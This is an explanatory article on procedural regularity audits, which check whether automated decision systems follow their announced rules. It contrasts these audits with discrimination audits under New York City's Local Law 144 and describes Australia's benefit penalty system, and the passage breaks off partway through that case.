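# Procedural regularity audits: checking whether automated decision systems follow their announced rules

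## What procedural regularity means and how a system violates it

A procedural regularity audit checks whether an automated decision system applied the rule its operator said it would apply, in the same way, to everyone. It does not assess whether the rule was a good one. An automated decision system is software, together with the data it reads and the steps staff carry out around it, that makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a visa, whose tax return an inspector opens, or which traveller gets a second search at the airport.

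A computer executes its program exactly, but the program itself may contain errors that make a system break its announced rules. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine controlled partly by software, won approval on the strength of its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug let it give unsafe levels of radiation, which led to six accidents and three deaths. The commission that reviewed the accidents blamed overconfidence for the failure of engineers and operators to prevent the fault, or to recognise it even after several accidents. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article, uses the case to argue that without strong evidence that a system is correct, even its author cannot reliably claim that it will follow a policy, and no overseer should believe the claim.

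These audits rest on the same article's definition of procedural regularity, which requires a system to reach its decisions by "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". The definition has two parts, and a system can satisfy one without the other. A program that puts every taxpayer in the wrong bracket is consistent but breaks the announced rule. An office fails the consistency requirement if it follows its published policy for ninety-nine applicants but lets a clerk decide the hundredth on a whim.

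An announced rule can keep some details secret. If a tax agency published the exact signs of fraud it looks for, tax cheats would soon avoid them, and a lender may have trade secrets to protect. Kroll and colleagues ask, at a minimum, that overseers know the system decides by some rule, and that each participant know that she went through the same procedure as everyone else and that nobody designed it to disadvantage her in particular. Publishing the rule would not be enough to show her this, because a person whom a guard has just patted down can read the whole selection policy and still wonder whether the policy or an official picked her.

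### The four conditions

Kroll and colleagues break the idea into four properties that well-designed software can guarantee.

Every decision must come from the same policy or rule. Some machine learning systems update after each decision, using every new case as training data. If a lender uses one, identical applicants on Tuesday and Wednesday face slightly different rules and may get different answers, even though the lender's published policy has not changed. The lender could reply that the announced rule was the learning procedure, which stayed the same. That reply is fair only if the lender announced the rule in those terms and kept the training data in its original order, because otherwise nobody can work out which rule was in force on Tuesday.

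The operator must also specify the rule in full, and record it reliably, before anyone knows who the particular subjects will be. This makes it harder to write a rule that targets a particular person. The article's example is a risk score for tax audits that gives extra weight to filers with a particular postal code, gender and birth month. Two genders and twelve months make 24 combinations, so in a postal code with a few dozen filers the extra weight may fall on only one or two people, even though the rule names no one. Fixing the score before the returns arrive only partly solves this, since an official with a grudge may already know a neighbour's birthday. But it does prevent the official from trying different weights on the actual returns until the intended person ranks highest.

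Decisions must also be reproducible, meaning that anyone with the specified policy and the inputs for a decision must be able to reach the same decision again. Programs that draw random samples often fail this requirement unintentionally. By convention, they use the time of day as the seed, the starting value from which a program computes all its random choices, so the same code run on the same data an hour later gives a different sample. Unless the operator recorded the time as an input, a replay (rerunning a past case to compare it with the original outcome) cannot confirm what happened.

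Finally, where a decision needs random inputs, no interested party may control them. A corrupt official running a lottery can break this condition by rerunning the program until a friend wins. The official can also generate a batch of coin flips first and then reorder the cases so that chosen people get the favourable flips. Recording the seed prevents neither trick. For example, if the seed is the clock time, an official who records the time of the winning run makes the draw reproducible but can still choose the winner. The random values must also be unpredictable, because an operator who can foresee the winning slots can put favourites into them.

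The article mainly argues that designers should build in these four properties from the start, using tools such as commitments, which lock in a file's contents without revealing them, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing more. Most auditors will meet systems that weren't built this way, but they can use the four properties as a list of questions to ask.

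### Sorting the violations

Five letters make the questions more exact. Let R be the announced rule: what law, published policy, specification or public statement gives as the system's way of deciding. Let F be the implemented rule, meaning what the deployed system does as a matter of course, staff steps included. Let x stand for the inputs in one case, s for the seed if chance plays a part, and y for the outcome the person received. The outcome agrees with the announced rule when

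y = R(x, s).

A case is a departure when this equation fails, or when the office reached y by some procedure other than the announced one.

R often allows more than one answer, although the equation assumes there is only one. Kroll and colleagues point out that code describes itself exactly, while laws and policies are typically imprecise, often on purpose. Where the announced rule leaves room for judgement, R(x, s) is a set of permitted outcomes, and an auditor can only check whether y is in that set and whether the right person exercised the judgement.

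With that proviso, violations fall into five classes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Violation | In the notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation of the rule into code | F(x, s) ≠ R(x, s) for some x, in the same way every time | The policy grants a benefit to people earning up to 1,000 a month; the code tests for "less than 1,000" |
| Faulty execution | F agrees with R, but in some runs y ≠ F(x, s) | One of ten servers has an outdated software component and rounds differently |
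| Special treatment of named people | F depends on who the person is, as well as on x and s | Two applicants have identical files, and a staff list moves one of them to the front |
| Unrecorded change of rule | F on Monday ≠ F on Friday, with a single R on record | An engineer raises a threshold midweek and writes nothing down |
| Manipulated randomness | y = R(x, s), but an interested party chose s | An operator repeats a draw until a friend wins |

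Mistranslation is the most consistent of these. Everyone who earns exactly 1,000 loses the benefit, on every day and in every office, so an auditor can find the error only by comparing the results with R, not by comparing claimants with one another. Such errors are likely because a programmer has to give a word like "income" one definite meaning even where the legislature did not. Kroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who in 2008 described systemic errors in automated decisions on eligibility for federal benefits.

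A program can run incorrectly even when its text contains no errors. Most programs rely on other software, and in some technologies the same line of code can have a radically different meaning depending on the version of a single component. Incorrect settings can also cause failures. Airbus said that a software configuration error caused one of its A400M military transports to crash. An auditor who reads only the program text therefore examines only part of F.

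Special treatment is hard to find for a different reason. It often benefits the person who receives it, and someone whom an official has quietly exempted from a tax audit will not complain. Kroll and colleagues note that a regime in which individuals audit their own decisions cannot deal adequately with departures that favour the individual. A rule can also single people out without naming them, as the tax score does by including postal code and birth month. If the agency had announced that score, y = R(x, s) would hold for every filer, and the fault would lie in R, which was never a general rule.

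Changing a rule is not necessarily a violation. Operators of search engines and spam filters change their rules regularly because people learn to game them. If there is a dated record of each version, an auditor can check cases before the change against the old announced rule and cases after it against the new one. Without that record, the auditor cannot tell which rule a given applicant was entitled to.

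Manipulated randomness is hard to detect from outcomes, because any result that some value of the random input s could have produced is consistent with the design of the process, however unlikely it looks. Someone who wants a friend to win can rerun the draw until the friend does. If the friend has probability p of winning an honest draw, the chance of at least one win in k repetitions is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at one in a hundred, 300 repetitions raise that chance to about 95 percent. A person drawing numbered balls from a drum would need many hours for that many draws, but a computer can run thousands or even millions in minutes. An auditor therefore needs evidence of where s came from and how many times the program ran, which the list of winners doesn't provide.

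### Audit, code review, black-box test

The word "audit" has two meanings in this field. Social scientists use it for studies that send matched inputs into a decision process and compare the outputs, without examining how the process works inside. The legal scholar Ian Ayres used this method in 1991 to test whether car dealers bargained differently with women and minorities. Software engineers use the word more broadly. Standard 1028 of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, as quoted by Kroll and colleagues, defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes" to applicable regulations, specifications, plans or procedures. A procedural regularity audit is an audit in the engineers' sense. The system has to conform to R, and the auditor may use any method that shows whether it does.

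Code review, which computer scientists call static analysis, means studying a program without running it. It can show what data the program takes in, what kinds of output it can give, and where it branches, such as at an income threshold or an odd special case. On its own, it reveals little about how the program interacts with its surroundings, such as the clock that supplies a random seed.

A black-box test examines a system's inputs and outputs but not its code. Unlike code review, it examines the system as it actually runs, but it covers only the inputs the tester thought to try. A form with thirty yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion combinations of answers. Black-box tests also reveal little about why a system gave a particular result. Suppose two nearly identical applicants get opposite answers. The program may contain a special case for one of them, the two may fall on either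 side of a legitimate threshold, or the rule may be very sensitive to small differences. A special case would be a serious violation and a legitimate threshold would be the rule working as announced, but they look the same from outside. An operator may also prepare for the test. Volkswagen designed its engine control software to defeat emissions tests, so good test results were no evidence of what the cars did on the road.

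For these reasons Kroll and colleagues rank black-box evaluation as the least powerful available method. They prefer white-box testing, in which the tester reads the code and uses it to choose the inputs. If the code shows that the outcome changes only at a single threshold, the tester can try one case below it and one above instead of thousands. The ranking is logically convincing, because a tester with the code can also run any test available to an outsider. It is less useful to journalists or claimants if the operator refuses them access to the code.

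### Legal and philosophical roots

Lawyers developed most of these ideas before there were computers to audit. Kroll and colleagues trace procedural regularity to the due process guarantee of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, and they find related requirements in the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, and in the rules for civil trials. Their leading case is *Marchant v. Pennsylvania R. Co* (1894). The Pennsylvania Railroad had built an elevated line on its own land across the street from Edward Marchant's house and business in Philadelphia. Marchant sued, alleging that the steam trains had made the building unfit to live in. He won at trial, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court found no denial of due process, because Marchant had received a full and fair trial and the law that defeated his claim consisted of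 general provisions that applied to everyone in the same position and had not been made to affect him individually.

Unequal outcomes are not in themselves departures from a rule, as the case shows. Elsewhere on Filbert Street the tracks occupied the public roadway, and the court accepted that a railway could be liable to an owner whose premises faced such tracks. That gave Marchant no claim, because the facts differed and so the outcomes could too. In the notation, the two situations are different values of x under the same R.

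*Marchant* is slightly weaker support than the article suggests. The court held that general rules and a fair trial were sufficient for due process, which is not quite the same as holding that they were necessary. The doctrine that agencies must follow their own regulations is a closer precursor to procedural regularity. Its classic statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954).

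Joseph Accardi, born in Italy, entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without inspection or a visa. He did not dispute that the government could deport him. In 1948 he applied for suspension of deportation, which the Attorney General could grant at his discretion. The Attorney General had delegated that discretion by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which had to exercise its own judgement. According to the petition, in October 1952, before the case reached the Board, the Attorney General announced a plan to deport certain "unsavory characters" and circulated a confidential list of a hundred names, including Accardi's, among immigration staff and Board members. The Board rejected Accardi's application in April 1953.

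The Court held that, if this was true, Accardi was entitled to a new hearing without the list. While the regulations remained in operation, the Attorney General could not "sidestep the Board or dictate its decision in any manner". The Court objected to the Board's alleged failure to exercise its discretion at all, "contrary to existing valid regulations". It did not review how the Board had used its discretion, and it allowed that Accardi might lose again at an honest hearing. The alleged conduct was special treatment of named people, and it would have departed from the regulations even if the outcome had been the same. Accardi also complained of unequal results, arguing that the Board granted relief in all similar cases, but the Court dismissed that argument in a footnote as wholly frivolous.

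Four justices dissented, arguing that suspension of deportation was an act of grace, like a pardon, and that nobody had a legal right to it. They saw the Board as merely the Attorney General's staff, so showing that he had put too much pressure on them could not invalidate what was legally his own decision. This objection carries weight whenever a system exercises a power that belongs to an official. The majority answered that the Attorney General had made a rule about how to use his power and was bound by it until it changed. Accardi later failed to prove his claim about the list. The trial court found that the Board had decided freely, and he lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). Even if a list exists and includes a person's name, it takes evidence to show that the list influenced the decision.

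Philosophers call the same requirement congruence, as in the section of Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) titled "Congruence between Official Action and Declared Rule". Fuller, an American legal philosopher, imagined a King Rex who tries to be a great lawgiver and repeatedly fails, and drew from those failures eight principles that rules must meet to count as law. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) goes through them. Several match the conditions of a regular computer system: laws must be general, which corresponds to one rule for every decision; they must be public and not retroactive, which corresponds to an announced rule fixed in advance; and officials must apply them as declared. None of the eight corresponds to randomness. Fuller based the principles on respect, because he thought that judging people by secret or retroactive rules shows indifference to their ability to understand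 a rule and guide their actions by it.

Congruence can be defined in more than one way. Harmon first states the principle as a duty to administer rules consistently with their purpose, then adopts a shorter version from the philosopher David Luban, that officials must administer and enforce the law "as it is written". A program that rejects an application one minute after the deadline, on a day when the office's own website was down, follows the text but arguably defeats the purpose. Fuller goes further in a passage from the 1969 edition, reproduced by the blogger DBx (2021), and asks governments to respect the "justified expectations" that their past conduct has created where no announced rule applies. Auditors must mostly start from the written text, because purposes and expectations do not yield a definite R(x, s) to compare with y. But when the text leaves a gap, an office's settled practice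 is a reasonable place to look for the missing part of the rule.

### What the concept leaves out

Fuller called the eight principles an "internal morality" of law. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that they were rules of efficiency, since an efficient poisoner could satisfy similar principles and nobody would speak of the morality of poisoning. According to Luban, many people accept that law cannot exist without the eight principles, but most reject the claim that they are moral principles. Whoever is right about law in general, Hart's point applies to audits, because an operator can apply a cruel or stupid rule with complete regularity. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that whether a procedure rests on sound reasoning is a separate question.

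Accuracy is also separate from procedural regularity. Citron described algorithms for identifying potential terrorists as crude, with a high rate of false positives. Such an algorithm could meet all four conditions and still flag innocent travellers under the announced rule.

Whether an audit tests the lawfulness of a rule depends on which document the auditor uses as the standard. If the standard is an agency's manual, a system that follows the manual passes, even when the manual contradicts the statute behind it. The same system would fail an audit against the statute. Readers therefore learn very little from a finding of compliance unless the auditor names the document used.

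Procedural regularity does not guarantee fairness between groups. If the announced rule includes a promise, such as a lender's promise to ignore race, an auditor can check whether the system keeps it. But a rule that keeps this promise can still turn down far more people from one group than from another, and a procedural regularity audit does not cover that effect. The rule of law is sometimes defined just as narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* treats it as one ideal among several, alongside human rights and social justice, and notes that theorists sometimes confine it to form and procedure, whatever the content of the policies. Kroll and colleagues argue that regularity should be established first, because it is fruitless to study an algorithm's properties if nobody can show that the algorithm made the decisions. This applies to anyone examining the rule,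 but not to someone who only wants to count how many men and women got the job, since that can be done from a list of the people hired.

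## How these audits differ from discrimination audits

A discrimination audit checks whether a system treats people differently because of their membership in a protected group, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, or whether a neutral rule produces unequal outcomes for those groups, which they call disparate impact. The first step is to count outcomes by group, such as how many men and how many women got a job. A system can pass a discrimination audit and fail a procedural regularity audit, or the other way round.

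### Two systems with opposite results

In an invented example, two groups of 5,000 people, A and B, apply to each of two systems. System 1 applies its announced rule without a single mistake. It approves 2,500 people in group A and 1,500 in group B, or 50 and 30 percent. Discrimination auditors often summarise such figures as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For group B it is

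0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

That is a large gap, but a procedural regularity audit would find no departures, since everyone received the outcome that the rule gives.

System 2 has a rule under which 2,000 people in each group qualify. It wrongly refuses 200 of them and wrongly approves 200 others, so the number of approvals in each group is

2,000 − 200 + 200 = 2,000.

Both groups have an approval rate of 40 percent, so the impact ratio is 1.00. Yet 400 people in each group received the wrong outcome, which makes 800 departures in 10,000 cases, or 8 percent. The system refused one in ten of the people who qualified. The approval rates don't show these errors because the wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals cancel out in the total.

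The two faults also take different amounts of evidence to find. Suppose an auditor can examine only 50 random cases from each system, 25 from each group. Checking System 2's cases against its announced rule has a 1 − 0.92^50, or about 98 percent, chance of revealing at least one departure. In System 1's cases, the auditor should expect 12 or 13 approvals from group A and 7 or 8 from group B. That is weak evidence that the groups' approval rates differ, because a gap of five or more would occur about one time in five even if everyone had the same 40 percent chance of approval.

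### Five points of difference

| | Procedural regularity audit | Discrimination audit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The announced rule | An outside norm of equality |
| Unit of analysis | The single case | The group |
| Data needed | The rule, the software version, the inputs and the logs | Protected attributes and outcomes |
| Proof of failure | One unexplained departure | A disparity across many cases |
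| Operator's defences | The rule permitted the outcome, or a recorded exception or change of rule covers it | Chance or poor data produced the gap, or a legitimate requirement explains it |

Unlike a definite rule, a norm of equality doesn't give a right answer for each case, so somebody has to decide which groups to compare, on which outcome, and how large a gap to tolerate. In employment, US federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. System 1's ratio is well below 0.8. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

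*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition for audits that certify compliance. The criteria must be public and must let an auditor reach an unambiguous, evidence-based opinion on whether the system meets each one. A regularity audit can satisfy this condition if the announced rule is precise, but a discrimination audit can do so only after someone has set a threshold or replaced the question "is this system fair?" with something checkable, such as whether the company tested the system for disparate impact.

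Who can discover the fault depends on whether it appears in a single case or only across many. A woman whom System 2 wrongly refused could find the error by checking her file against the rule, but a refused applicant in group B of System 1 would learn from her file only that she was refused under the rule. Kroll and colleagues list nondiscrimination among the properties of a rule that reviewers can examine only across individuals.

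Regularity auditors and discrimination auditors may ask the same office for almost entirely different records. A regularity auditor can often work without knowing anybody's race or sex, while a discrimination auditor can calculate an impact ratio without seeing the rule. A missing log prevents the regularity auditor from verifying the cases it covered, whereas missing race data for a thousand applicants makes every ratio that depends on race uncertain.

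A single departure from the announced rule disproves the claim that the system applied it in every case, although it doesn't show how common departures are. A disparity between groups usually needs further argument to establish discrimination. Under US employment law, for example, an employer whose neutral requirement has a disparate impact can still defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

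A good reason for departing from the policy is not a defence in a regularity audit. If a clerk approves someone outside the policy because it made no sense in that person's case, the decision may be kind and even wise, but it is still a departure unless the policy allowed for it. Showing that the same rule was applied to everyone is a complete defence in a regularity audit, but it does not answer a claim of disparate impact, which is a complaint about the rule's effects.

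### New York City's Local Law 144

In November 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which requires discrimination audits for some hiring software. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has conducted a "bias audit" of it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

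New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

For tools that select or classify candidates, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity category that employers report to the federal government. For tools that score candidates, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratios, and does the same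 for combinations of sex and race. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and must state how many people were excluded because their sex or race was unknown.

The median is an odd cutoff, because few employers hire the top half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only people who score above 80, and 40 men and 10 women do, the ratio that matters to the applicants is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits, made the general criticism in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. They argue that neither the median metric nor the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules can reliably detect bias, because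 both miss differences elsewhere in the distribution.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. It doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although DCWP refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, as Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) explains. An employer could publish System 1's ratio of 0.60 and keep using the system without violating Local Law 144, while an employer using System 2 could publish a perfect score.

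The required calculation does not involve an announced rule. The auditor does not have to find out what the employer or vendor said the tool would do, whether the tool did it, or whether any particular applicant got the right result. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors must decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

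Discrimination auditors may pool data from several employers who use the same tool. These employers often set different cut-off scores, which a regularity audit would count as different implemented rules, so the pooled figures may not match any one employer's practice. An employer can meet its obligation with an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions.

### What reviews of the law found

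Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report estimated that more than 98 percent of them use applicant tracking software. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because much of that software may fall outside the legal definition, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs is covered. Earlier researchers had called this situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

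Of the audits they found, 53 percent reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The true number could be higher, since 83 percent lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. If a group has n known applicants, of whom k were successful, and m further applicants are of unknown group, then the group's real selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

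k / (n + m) ≤ rate ≤ (k + m) / (n + m).

The lower limit on a group's selection rate assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. If 400 of 1,000 known women were selected and the sex of another 500 applicants is unknown, the women's rate could be anywhere from 27 percent (400 / 1,500) to 60 percent (900 / 1,500). If the men's rate is 40 percent, the reported impact ratio would be 1.00, but the real one could be as low as 0.67.

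By this method, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The method assumes that all the applicants whose group is unknown belong to the same group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is extreme and unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Both figures are shares of published ratios that are too uncertain to rule out a value below 0.8, not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

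Some auditors also failed to follow the city's method. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54 percent of the audits contained at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In a few tables, the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, though the law requires that date. These are failures to follow a stated procedure, and finding them didn't require a view about what counts as discrimination.

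In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also in effect checked the procedural regularity of DCWP's enforcement of a discrimination law, and found that the agency had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office as its procedures required.

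They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Six months earlier, Mayuga (2025) had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. If most callers never reach the agency, a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. Mayuga also acknowledged that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

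DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It is less clear whether employers will notice the changes. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) described many cases brought under Mayuga's successor against delivery apps, employment agencies and others, but none enforcing Local Law 144. By November the agency had a larger budget and a new research division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, named algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities.

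### Where the two audits meet

A system that enforces a rule against only one group fails both audits. Suppose System 3's announced rule requires proof of address. In each group of 5,000 people, 2,500 meet every other condition, but 1,000 of those 2,500 have no proof of address. Staff enforce the requirement in group B and quietly waive it in group A, so they approve 2,500 people in A and 1,500 in B, an impact ratio of 0.60.

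A discrimination auditor working from outcomes would get the same figures for System 3 as for System 1. A regularity auditor would find 1,000 departures in System 3 and none in System 1, and this changes the remedy. Closing the gap in System 1 requires changing the rule, whereas staff could bring System 3's impact ratio to 1.00 by applying the existing rule to everyone or by dropping the requirement for everyone.

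All 1,000 departures from the announced rule are approvals in group A. Every refusal in group B was correct under that rule, so an auditor who started from the complaints of refused applicants could find nothing wrong. The auditor has to replay approvals as well as refusals, then count the departures separately for each group. That count requires data on protected attributes, even in a regularity audit.

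The two audits also overlap when a lender promises to ignore race, a promise that Kroll and colleagues say their techniques for proving regularity can cover. If a stands for the applicant's recorded race, x for the other inputs and s for any random seed, the promise is that

R(x, a, s) = R(x, a′, s)

for every pair of values a and a′. The auditor can take a past case, change only the recorded race, and run it again with the same seed. A different outcome means that the system used race and broke the promise. The same outcome is weaker evidence, because the test changes only one field. A postal code elsewhere in the file may carry much of the same information, and a member of staff may have met the applicant. System 1 might pass this test in all 10,000 cases.

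An operator could also promise a result, such as that no group's impact ratio will fall below 0.8. That minimum then becomes part of the announced rule, and a ratio of 0.7 would break it even if no single decision was wrong. Replaying cases one at a time can't detect this, so the regularity auditor has to calculate impact ratios, as a discrimination auditor would.

### Whether regularity lends legitimacy to bad rules

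Critics can object that a regularity audit makes a bad rule look respectable. System 1 refuses 3,500 people in group B, and its operator could truthfully announce that independent auditors had examined 10,000 decisions without finding an error. Most people who heard this would probably conclude that the system was fair.

Experience with Local Law 144 gives some support to the objection. When the law took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law has never required. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the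 researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. If people overstate the results of audits that measure group outcomes, they will surely also overstate the results of procedural regularity audits, which don't measure those outcomes.

Defenders of regularity audits reply that nobody can properly challenge a rule without knowing that it is the one in use. Suppose group B's lawyers attack System 1's published policy. If the operator can answer that staff often depart from the policy, or that the software has since changed, the lawyers may spend years on a document that had little to do with their clients' refusals. A clean regularity audit shows that the 3,500 refusals followed the published policy, so the operator can no longer blame the gap on a bug or on staff who ignored the policy.

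In New York's pooled audits, for example, an applicant who reads an impact ratio of 0.6 on an employer's website often can't tell whose applicants it describes, which version of the tool produced it or where the employer set its cut-off. The ratio is evidence of a disparity, but she can't connect it to a rule that anyone applied to her.

The reply is partly convincing, but it assumes that critics can see the rule. If an auditor confirms that a tax agency followed a rule whose important parts are secret, this makes the agency more credible but does little to help its critics. The reply also overstates how much a challenger needs. In a disparate impact claim, outcomes alone can show that something needs explaining, and the challenger can look for the rule later.

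The objection therefore applies only to audits that operators publish without the rule or instead of examining its effects. Auditors can partly address it by printing as much of the rule as they can beside the finding and stating that they did not assess whether the rule was fair, but they can't stop an operator from quoting the finding alone.

### Systems that do not work

Arguments about whether a hiring tool is fair often assume that it works, meaning that people with high scores would do the job better. If it doesn't work, it turns people away for no good reason, even if it treats all groups equally.

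The calculation in Local Law 144 can't detect this. A program that ignored every application and gave each person a random score would do very well. With 5,000 people in each group, its impact ratio would be above 0.95 in about 99 runs out of 100. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real decisions, and some of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected contained applicant scores made with a standard random number function in Python. Those audits didn't measure how the tools treat applicants, because the tools hadn't produced the scores.

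A regularity audit would catch the random scorer if the vendor had said precisely enough what the tool does. If the stated rule is "awards one point for each year of relevant experience", an auditor can compute the points and compare them with the tool's scores. "Finds the best candidates" is too vague to define an R(x, s). Even a tool that counts years of experience perfectly may be useless if experience is unrelated to job performance, and checking that requires tracking how the people hired perform.

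Consumer protection law can also address products that don't do what their sellers claim, and it requires no comparison between groups. DCWP enforces a city law against deceptive trade practices as well as Local Law 144. But the deceptive practices law, as WilmerHale quotes it, covers the sale of "consumer goods or services". That fits a bank customer whom a lender misled about its scoring system far more easily than it fits a job applicant, since the employer bought the hiring tool.

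## Writing down what the system promised to do

An auditor cannot compare a decision with the announced rule until someone has written the whole rule down, and operators seldom have. Part of it may be in a statute, part in a staff manual and part in a sales brochure, and the parts may disagree. The auditor therefore starts by collecting every statement of the rule, then ranks them in case they conflict and rewrites each one as a requirement that a particular case either meets or breaks.

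### Collecting and ranking the statements

For a public agency, the auditor looks for the rule first in the statute, then in regulations, published policy, staff instructions and the technical specification. A company's rule is more likely to be in its contracts, terms of service and marketing. Letters to applicants count too, since many people never see any other version of the rule. The auditor records each document's exact wording, who issued it and when it was in force, because the rule that applies to a decision is the one in force when the decision was made.

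Public law has a mostly settled ranking for rules that conflict. A statute overrides a regulation, a regulation overrides a policy, and a policy overrides the programmers' specification. Private operators have no such ranking, so the auditor has to choose one and state it. A sensible order is the law, then the contract with the person affected, then the company's public statements. The operator's contract with its software vendor comes last because the people affected never saw it.

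A statute and a policy can differ without conflicting. Suppose a statute allows an agency to cancel a payment, and the agency promises in its policy never to do so for a first offence. Officers can follow both, so the promise becomes part of the announced rule. If the policy instead requires officers to cancel every time, it removes all the discretion the statute gave them. The auditor should then test the system against the statute and report the policy as a fault.

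The auditor then has to put each statement into a form that can be tested. "We assess applications fairly and promptly" is too vague to test. "An officer decides each complete application within 30 days of receiving it" can be tested once the auditor has settled which data field shows that an application is complete and which date counts as receipt. A good test sentence specifies who acts, under what condition, whether they must or may act, and by when.

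### Building the traceability table

A traceability table links each legal or policy requirement to a business rule, the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The business rule is the plain-language instruction that programmers turn into software. In the earlier example, a benefit goes to people earning up to 1,000 a month. The requirement is the policy's own sentence, and the business rule might be "pay if monthly income is 1,000 or less". The code cell gives the file, line and version where the comparison happens. The test uses an applicant who earns exactly 1,000 a month.

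The auditor fills in the table from left to right, with one row for each testable sentence. Policy staff supply the document containing the business rule, since their memory of it is not enough, and programmers point to the code. If staff carry out the requirement by hand, the code cell holds the screen or written instruction they use. Someone who has not read the code should write the test from the requirement in the first column, because a test written from the business rule can only show that the programmers followed that rule.

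The auditor then works through the table in reverse, looking for the requirement behind each branch in the code that can change an outcome. With both passes done, the auditor has found any requirements that were never implemented and any rules in the code that were never announced. When a law or policy changes, every cell to the right of the changed requirement is unverified until someone checks it again. Hundreds of people in Australia lost their income when nobody did this check.

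### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Since July 2018, Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise people on unemployment benefits who miss compulsory tasks, such as job applications and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, private employment services providers record most of the failures, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. A largely automated computer system connects these organisations.

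A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, and two reviews of whether she can meet her requirements, she enters the "Penalty Zone". Her first failure there costs her one week's payment, and her second costs her two weeks' payment. After a third, she loses her payment, gets nothing for four weeks and has to reapply.

Before a cancellation, an officer at Services Australia considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment immediately. That matched the law until April 2022. Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said that, where someone had persistently failed without a reasonable excuse, DEWR's Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment. (The Secretary is the department's most senior official, and Services Australia's officers use the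 power on the Secretary's behalf.)

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may", so an officer who found no excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment with a provider but turned up later that day.

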